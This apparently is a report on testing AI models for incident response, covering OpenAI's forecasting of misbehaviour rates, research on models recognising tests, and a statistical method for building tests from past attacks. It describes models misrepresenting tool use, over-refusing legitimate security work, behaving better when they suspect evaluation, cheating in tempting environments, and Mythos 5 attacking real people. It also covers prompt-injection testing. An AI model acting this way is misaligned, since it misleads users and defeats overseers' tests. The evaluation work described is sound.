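OpenAI's forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 7. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
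| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Williams and colleagues compared the method with OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in seven. Three of the six cases that the difficult prompts missed concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the prompts on that subject, so the test could not show a change.

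The simulation did less well against the much simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. It was more accurate on 11 of the 20 behaviours but not on average. Among the behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate on eight of 11. This last comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on rates that changed, and a developer doesn't know beforehand which ones will. The results support using the method to see which problems are likely to get worse, but not to predict exact rates.

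The researchers also made their final forecasts after GPT-5.4's release. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered a new set on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the researchers could not have fitted the forecasts to those rates. But only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release the model, and their advantage over the difficult prompts was small enough to be chance (p = 0.13).

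To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users were the same as in real use, so any difference had to come from the simulation. This difference explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that they ran the model through different software from the real product, and say they have since fixed this. If so, the software around the model changed how it behaved, as with Anthropic's server faults.

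The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success, a retrospective test on GPT-5.1 which showed that it would have found calculator hacking before the release. Calculator hacking was the only new misbehaviour OpenAI knows of in those ChatGPT conversations, and it was fairly common, so the result doesn't show that the audit would find something rare.

### Replaying the work of agents

An old chat is easy to replay because it consists of text. An agent's session is harder to replay because the agent also reads files, runs commands and calls other services, all of which may give different results now. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

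OpenAI's solution in 2026 was to simulate the tools with a second language model. When the agent runs a command, this simulator writes a plausible result. It can consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past tool results, and it has read-only access to network services. OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 sessions its employees had run in Codex with GPT-5.4, replaying them with GPT-5.5.

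A judge running on GPT-5.4 then received pairs of endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Without the extra materials, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour roughly matched those in the real sessions.

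Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original session helps the simulator less when the new model takes a different path from its predecessor. If the old agent searched one server while investigating a break-in and the new one searches another, the simulator has to invent the log that the new agent finds there. That log may look real to a judge but could still point to the wrong intruder.

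### How often models recognise a test

Tests built from real conversations also give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. If a model recognises a test, which is called evaluation awareness, and behaves better in it, its score will overstate how well it behaves in real use. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three kinds of remedy: make the test resemble real use, limit what models learn about testing during training, and suppress the awareness itself. OpenAI's method is of the first kind.

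Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked the model to classify transcripts as tests or real use, searched its written reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and searched that reasoning for thoughts about how someone was overseeing or grading it.

| Measure | Real conversations | Artificial tests |
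|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 classified the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| Its reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Its reasoning considered oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. On the other two measures, the simulated and real rates were within a factor of 2.6 of each other. The artificial tests were recognizable by their format, such as exam questions or requests for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

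GPT-5.2 was classifying conversations it had written, which may have helped. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that models' guesses depend on which company's model wrote the conversation. Transcripts by Claude got different ratings from those by GPT and Gemini models, and the gap remained after the researchers replaced the last nine messages. Someone who tests Claude on old ChatGPT conversations may therefore get a misleading measure of its awareness. *EvalDetectBench* recommends testing a model on conversations from its own family. OpenAI can do this for its own models, but most outsiders can't.

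The possibility of being tested comes up far more often in the reasoning of newer models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one pre-release test, the possibility of being in an evaluation came up in 96% of Claude Mythos 5.2's runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

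A model may consider whether it is in a test without concluding that it is. The 96% should also be compared with how often Mythos 5.2 considers the same question in real work, where a strange log or a missing file might prompt it too.

Anthropic uses a stricter measure, looking inside the model for signs that it is treating the situation as a test and that this affects a real choice. Its investigators found such signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts from an automated audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

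Switching to an open-weight model does not avoid the problem. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is evaluating them, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

In some experiments, models' awareness of being tested had a large effect on their behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed this awareness and less when researchers added it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment that put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected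 Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but a drop that large in one version and not in the other is hard to attribute to chance.

In contrast, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in similar real work. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. But telling it what the evaluation was for substantially improved its results if the stated purpose was correct, and substantially worsened them if it was wrong. The gap between test and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

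The two findings may be compatible. In the added line, peralice told Fable that the benchmark measured behaviour, which partly gave away its purpose. The purpose a model attributes to a test could matter more than whether it recognises that it is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* gives some support for this. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when its reasoning described a test of its boundaries.

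This makes it hard to predict whether a defender who tries out a model on an invented break-in will see more refusals than in a real one, or fewer. A model given an attack log in a test may think it is being checked for whether it refuses dangerous requests, and decline. It may also treat the log as a reading exercise and explain every command. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, by Abdelnabi and Salem, describes a further possibility, that a model could comply more readily with a harmful request because it thinks the consequences aren't real.

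A model's reasoning also may not show everything the model has noticed. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most open-weight models almost never mention being in a test, and warns that a model can act on the awareness that it is being tested without saying so. The 0.018% figure for GPT-5.2 is therefore a minimum.

Models also make the opposite mistake and treat real events as a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often argued, on invalid grounds, that these people were simulated. But in many cases it attacked even though, when asked directly, it said that this would harm real people, so confusion about the setting can't fully explain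 its behaviour. Newer models behaved better in such tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because the newer models were trained better or because they realised they were being tested. More tests that the models can recognise are unlikely to resolve that disagreement.

### The shortage of incidents in ordinary traffic

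A test made of ordinary conversations contains very few emergencies. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 concerns a live incident. The expected number in a sample of 200,000 is

$$200{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 2$$

About one such sample in seven would contain no incident requests. If a sample contains two and the model answers both, its refusal rate on incident requests could still be as high as 78% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for repeated trials.

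If the model refused half of all incident requests, the result would be disastrous for a security team, but those refusals would occur only once in every 200,000 conversations. OpenAI says its method can't measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so this failure would be right at that limit. To collect even 60 incident conversations, OpenAI would need a sample of six million, more than four times as many as Williams and colleagues analysed.

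OpenAI accepts this limit and presents the method as a supplement to tests with deliberately difficult prompts. Williams and colleagues also suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the overall rate for the oversampling. A security team wouldn't need the correction, because it wants to know the refusal rate on incidents, not on all conversations, but someone would still have to find enough incidents in the records.

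After several incidents with an agent that works for long periods, OpenAI paused the agent's internal use and turned the observed failures into new tests. The company reports that improving the model's results on those tests made it safer in real use. These tests came from incidents a model had caused, but a developer could also write tests based on cases in which its model failed someone dealing with an attack.

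### What the records leave out

The records OpenAI used contain especially little incident work. To protect privacy, the company included only users who let it use their data to improve models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, customers who connect their own software, and Codex. For technical reasons, it also left out conversations with attached files. A security team would probably use one of those business services or attach a log. Refusals reduce the amount of incident work in the records further, because a team that gives up on a model after it refuses continues its investigation elsewhere, as Hugging Face did.

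A recorded conversation also can't show how the user would have answered the new model. If the old model asked for the login records and the new one asks for network traffic, nobody knows what the user would have sent. OpenAI's test avoids this problem by stopping after one reply. OpenAI reports that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. That may well be true of average rates in ordinary chat, but it is less reassuring for an investigation that lasts hours, in which each answer determines what the team looks at next, or for refusals that begin partway through, as OpenCode reportedly experienced.

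Another limit is that the grader often can't recognise deception without the model's written reasoning. AISI found that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best model tested before it. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, graders will have less evidence to judge. This affects counts of refusals much less, because a refusal appears in the reply itself.

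Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's test because the conversations are private. Sheahan and Carroll tried a public substitute called WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users of older ChatGPT models agreed to have published. Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. For ordinary chat, that is close enough to be useful to an outside auditor.

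WildChat works much less well for agents. On the six behaviours most closely linked to agents' work, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times as large as on the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to help build newer public collections, with users' consent, that include long tasks and tool use. Until such collections exist, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own account of its results on agents. However, a security team with records of its own past incidents has material that is not in WildChat or OpenAI's ChatGPT sample.

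## How to test a model for use during an incident

A security team that keeps records of past attacks can use them to test whether a model will help with the next one. Nobody has compared teams that ran such a test with teams that didn't, so the case for each part of the test is indirect. Some parts follow from experiments on other kinds of work, and others rest on judgement.

### Test the service that staff will use

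The team should test the model with the same account, tools, settings and instructions that staff will have during an incident, and record that configuration with the results. An approved account may get answers that an ordinary one doesn't, and a provider's app may switch to a second model for a request that would return a refusal to a customer's own program.

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that supports this step. They gave a coding agent four scientific tasks, such as predicting how RNA molecules fold. They varied the information they gave the agent, whether it reasoned in writing, how firmly they asked it to check its answer, its time limit and which of three Qwen3.5 models it used. For each task they ran all 432 combinations five times. The information had a larger effect than the time limit or model size, and extra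 time helped only if the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it.

If incident work is similar, a page of notes about the company's network could matter more than the choice of model. A tester who writes careful background for every case would then get better results than an engineer who pastes in a log at 3 a.m. with a one-line question. The team should therefore test with the standing instructions it really uses, and on-call engineers should write the requests.

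Wiedmann and colleagues also found that asking the agent to check its answer had little effect on how much it checked, but giving it a dedicated checking tool changed its behaviour substantially. A team worried about invented timestamps would probably gain more from letting the model look up times in the log than from telling it to be careful.

### Build the test from past attacks

After the Hugging Face attack, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised defenders who plan to use a commercial model to "test it against real malicious artifacts before you need it". SANS, a security training organisation, bases this advice on a single case and reports no test of its own, but other results also support it. Opus and Fable refused very few investigations of logs from a public training exercise, but they refused a large part of Hugging Face's work.

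Each test case needs the log or file as the responders first saw it, the question they had to answer and the answer they eventually established. The material should keep its original length and the attacker's commands, because a model that explains a ten-line excerpt may still refuse to explain the whole file. Some cases should be false alarms or ordinary outages, because otherwise a model that reports an intruder in every log will score well.

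The recorded answers can be wrong too. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) warns that errors in an answer key distort measures of reliability even more than measures of accuracy. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Investigators often close an incident with an unconfirmed explanation, so the team should leave those cases out or score them separately.

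An attacker's files may also contain text aimed at the model, such as an instruction to ignore one account. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested for this kind of hijacking in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents that an agent had to read. Publicly known attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face switched to. When CAISI used software to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American commercial ones. CAISI did not hide instructions in attack logs, so a team should plant a few in the logs it uses for testing.

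### Score each kind of failure separately

Campbell and colleagues sorted the answers in their cyber defence study into flat refusals, refusals with an explanation or a deflection, and vague help without usable detail. Campbell and colleagues then combined all three into one refusal rate. An incident team should keep refusals, partial answers and wrong answers apart, because they do different amounts of damage. Suppose that two models give these results:

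| Result | Hosted model | Fallback model |
|---|---|---|
| Usable answer | 80% | 80% |
| Refusal | 14% | 1% |
| Partial answer | 4% | 7% |
| Wrong answer | 2% | 12% |

On a single score the models are equal. But if the team starts with the hosted model and sends refused requests to the fallback, it gets a usable answer in $80 + 0.14 \times 80 \approx 91\%$ of cases and a wrong one in about 4%. If it starts with the fallback, it gets a usable answer in about 81% and a wrong one in 12%, because a wrong answer gives nobody a reason to switch. (These figures assume that the fallback does as well on the refused cases as on the others. Those may be the logs with the most attack code, so the team should check.)

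The team should also measure how long it takes to get a usable result, including the time a person needs to check it. The share of runs that produce a usable result within a fixed time, such as 30 minutes, is a better measure than the average time, which leaves out runs that never finish. In Wiedmann and colleagues' experiment, the agent finished 95% of runs on one task and only 62% on another.

A model can do much of the scoring if people check it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. This matters because automated scoring can be wrong. In the cyber defence study, for example, the phrase search counted some answers as refusals when people did not. NIST adds that spot checks may miss infrequent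 behaviour such as cheating, and suggests that evaluators use AI tools to read more of the transcripts. In an incident test, those tools also read the attack code and may refuse to continue, so the team should not count their refusals as the tested model's.

### Include matched harmful requests

A team can lower its false refusals by choosing a model that refuses nothing, or by writing instructions that make a model less cautious. To check whether the model also helps with harmful requests, the team needs to pair each legitimate request with a similar harmful one. For the legitimate request, the team might give the model an attacker's script and ask what it did to the company's mail server. For the harmful one, the team would give it the same script and ask for a version that works on another company's server without setting off an alarm.

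Suppose new instructions cut refusals of the legitimate requests from 14% to 4% but raise compliance with the harmful ones from 5% to 30%. Someone who measured only refusals of legitimate requests would call the change a success. The pairs also help explain why a model refuses, because one that reacts only to attack code will tend to treat both requests in a pair alike.

CAISI's results show that the harmful requests in a test need to include some with no stated malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, but it never refused during ten tasks that involved developing attacks on a browser component and stated no such purpose. A team that tested only openly malicious requests would overestimate the model's guardrails.

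Matching the requests in this way depends mostly on judgement. A company should also care what its own security staff could make a model do, because an intruder or a dishonest employee may gain access to the same tool. If the model runs on the company's own machines, though, access controls and usage logs will probably protect the company better than refusals, which anyone who controls the model can remove.

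### How many incidents and how many runs

Suppose the team runs 40 archived incidents ten times each, and the model gives a usable answer in 80% of the 400 runs. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be two percentage points. But a model that refuses a log once will often refuse it again, so ten runs of one incident provide less information than ten runs of different incidents.

The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures how alike the runs of one incident are. It is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between incidents, with the rest coming from differences between runs of the same incident. For a success rate $p$, $n$ incidents and $m$ runs of each, the variance of the average is

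$$p(1-p)\left[\frac{\rho}{n}+\frac{1-\rho}{nm}\right] = \frac{p(1-p)}{nm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The last bracket is the design effect, the factor by which the correlation increases the variance. With a correlation of 0.6 and ten runs of each incident, it is

$$1 + 9 \times 0.6 = 6.4$$

The 400 runs therefore give as much information as about 62 independent runs (400/6.4). The standard error is 5.1 points instead of 2, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 90%. The table shows what other designs would achieve.

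| Incidents | Runs of each | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 32 | 7.0 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 62 | 5.1 |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 118 | 3.7 |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 250 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 59 | 5.2 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 66 | 4.9 |

More repeats shrink only the second term in the formula, so the team can shrink the first, $\rho/n$, only by adding incidents. However many times the team repeats them, 40 incidents can't give more information than about 67 independent runs (40/0.6). Halving the repeats from ten to five loses very little information, and using the freed runs to test 40 more incidents nearly doubles the total.

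The value of 0.6 is an assumption. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 for agents that answered research questions, mostly with 64 runs per question. Over that range, the team's 400 runs would be worth between about 107 and 50 independent ones. If a model always treats a given log the same way, the correlation is 1 and the 400 runs are worth only 40. The team should estimate the correlation from its own results. (It should also avoid a simpler formula in the same paper, which divides by the total number of runs and would give the misleading two-point error.)

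Adding incidents is often harder than adding runs, because someone has to find the records, remove secrets and establish the right answer. If preparing an incident costs $C$ and one run costs $c$, including scoring, the number of runs per incident that gives the smallest error for the money is

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

With a correlation of 0.6, this comes to about eight runs per incident if preparing an incident costs 100 times as much as a run, and two or three if it costs ten times as much. So ten runs of each incident can be reasonable for a team whose archive is in a poor state.

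Repeats also show which incidents the model refuses every time and which it refuses only on some runs. In 42% of the setups in Wiedmann and colleagues' experiment, the agent finished on some runs but not others, and comparing setups reliably took about five runs of each. The experiment had only four tasks, so it depended on repeats more than a test with 40 incidents would. Five runs of each incident seems a sensible start.

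#### Which question the margin of error answers

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarises a report from February 2026, distinguishes between a model's accuracy on the questions in a test and its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The team wants to know how the model will do in future incidents, so the standard error is 5.1 points. It would be about 1.3 points if the team cared only about its 40 old incidents, because then only the variation between runs would count.

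*PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design by agents, uses a method that a team could copy without assuming a value for the correlation. Software draws 40 incidents at random from the 40 in the archive, allowing repeats, then draws ten runs from each in the same way and calculates the average. It repeats this process several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the averages gives the margin of error for similar incidents. *PhysDesignBench* also reports an interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for its own score with the tasks held fixed, which leaves out uncertainty about how the agent would do on other tasks.

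If the model refuses nothing in the test, the team should still calculate the zero-failure bound from the 40 incidents, not the 400 runs. Such a model could still consistently refuse up to 7% of similar incidents. Even 40 may be too high. For example, three break-ins by one group with the same tools will probably resemble each other, and the team should then count them as one incident when it calculates the error.

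### Practise the switch to a fallback

A team may need a second model if the hosted one refuses requests or if its provider withdraws it, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Hugging Face recommends vetting a fallback in advance. This means putting it through the same test as the hosted model.

CAISI's assessment shows how to check a model that the team runs itself. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran a compressed version on its own servers. To rule out mistakes in the setup, it first reproduced the developer's published scores on two public tests. CAISI warns that copies hosted by others may give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

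The fallback may also be less capable. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of a set of hard hacking puzzles, compared with 48% for Opus 4.8 and 71% for GPT-5.5, both with their outer safeguards off. These scores differ more than one would expect from the report that rated the three models on a par. Solving puzzles isn't the same as reading logs, so the team needs its own comparison.

The team should then hold a drill in which the people on call investigate an archived incident that they haven't seen. Halfway through, the organiser cuts off the hosted model without warning. An observer records how long the staff take to decide to switch, how long the fallback takes to give its first usable answer, and what information they lose because it was only in the conversation with the first model. The drill is best held when the person who built the fallback is away, since a real incident may happen then too.

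No study has measured whether such drills shorten incidents, so this step rests on judgement. There is better evidence for testing people together with the model, because people in the Oxford medical trial did far worse with the models than the models did alone. To see whether something similar happens with its own staff, a team can also run the model alone on the drill's incident and compare the conclusions. A single drill can reveal a missing password or a server that nobody reserved, but it can't establish how often failures occur.

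### Watch for refusals and retest

A test result can go out of date even if the team changes nothing, because providers update models and classifiers. The team should count refusals in daily use, as Cisco Talos advises. But weeks may pass without an incident, and ordinary work reveals little about how the model would treat attack code.

One remedy is to send a small fixed set of incident requests every day. Suppose the set has 20 requests, the normal refusal rate is 1%, and two refusals in one day raise an alarm. If refusals are independent, a false alarm will occur on about 1.7% of days, or roughly once every two months. If a new classifier raises the refusal rate to 20%, the alarm has a 93% chance of going off on the first day. Each request should come from a different incident, so that one awkward log doesn't cause most of the alarms.

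The team also needs to decide in advance what it will do after an alarm. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of government and outside experts at three NIST workshops, where one participant complained that it was unclear what the plan was once someone found an anomaly. The team could plan to make the fallback the default, rerun the full test and contact the provider.

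After any change to the model, the account or the instructions, the team should rerun the same incidents and compare the results pair by pair. This removes the differences in difficulty between incidents. For two sets of results on the same cases, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which looks only at the cases where the results differ. Suppose that the old version handled 12 of 80 incidents that the new one failed, and the new one handled two that the old one failed. The test statistic is

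$$\frac{(|12-2|-1)^2}{12+2} \approx 5.8$$

A difference this large would occur less than 2% of the time if the two versions were equally good. The team should therefore look at the 12 lost cases before an incident happens.

### What official guidance covers

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide covers choosing what to measure, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI.

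According to Princeton's comment, the draft recommends that a test resemble the conditions of use as far as its purpose requires, that its cost be manageable, and that its report qualify any claims. The draft treats the choice of how many times to repeat a test mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeats to be a basic requirement, because an average can't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. They also want reports to distinguish between use with and without a person checking the agent's work. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist an investigator, but not to cancel credentials by itself.

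The International Network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, built on the draft in July. Its guide does not cover refusal testing, agent testing or how to build new tests. A security team that followed the guide exactly could therefore soundly test what a model knows and still miss the failure that Hugging Face encountered.

Two other NIST documents come closer to what such a team needs. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft four-stage method for organisations designing their own assessments, including those of agents. Rao and colleagues explain why testing has to continue after release, but mostly list unsolved problems, such as how to monitor a system without invading its users' privacy. They set no requirements, and practitioners at the workshops repeatedly asked for more guidance.

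### Objections to testing in this way

The full test takes a long time, mainly because people have to check the answers. At ten minutes each, 400 answers take about 67 hours to check. A small team may not have that time, but it can still find the worst problems with a much smaller test. If a model refuses half of all attack logs, testing it on five unrelated logs takes an afternoon and has a 97% chance of detecting the problem. If it refuses one log in ten, testing it on twenty has an 88% chance. The full test is for measuring lower failure rates and choosing between models that perform similarly.

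Confidential logs are harder to use. The team can replace names and passwords with invented ones in the same format, and stolen credentials from an old incident should no longer work. But it has to keep the attack commands, because those trigger the guardrails. Customer contracts or the law may require some logs to stay in-house, and the team can then test only its own model on them. This could bias the comparison, because the logs it is allowed to share with a provider could well be the least sensitive and the least like a serious break-in.

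Providers may also object to the test. Approved accounts may send malware for analysis, but a request to adapt an attack for another company's server is hard to justify as incident response. The team should ask the provider before sending the harmful twins. It should also send them last, because a run of risky-looking requests can trigger extra checks on the whole account and spoil the rest of the test. If the provider says no, the team can still run them on its fallback. It will learn less about how the hosted model treats misuse, but that is a reasonable trade-off for keeping its access.

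Tests become less informative as attackers change their methods and as old cases end up in training data. The International Network suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce the second risk. NIST is applying the same idea in a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, though PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will start with models that handle images. A security team can't keep its cases entirely private if it sends them to a provider that retains data. But it can add each new incident to the archive and hold a few back for the final choice between models.

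There is no good answer to the objection that the next incident may be unlike any in the archive. More runs don't help, because the margin of error covers only similar incidents. The team can at least calculate how much new kinds of incident could change the overall success rate. If the model succeeds on 80% of familiar incidents, and one future incident in ten is of a new kind, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 72% to 82%, before the usual margin of error. That range is tolerable as an average, but the team may need the most help with the new kind of attack.

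Reporting results by type of incident gives some warning of where the model may fail. If the model does well on ransomware and stolen passwords but badly on the archive's only two attacks through a supplier, the team has a reason to distrust it on unfamiliar types of attack. For the drill, the team could also ask outside testers to stage an attack that its staff have never seen. The staff would then have to decide when to stop relying on the model, with no earlier score to guide them.
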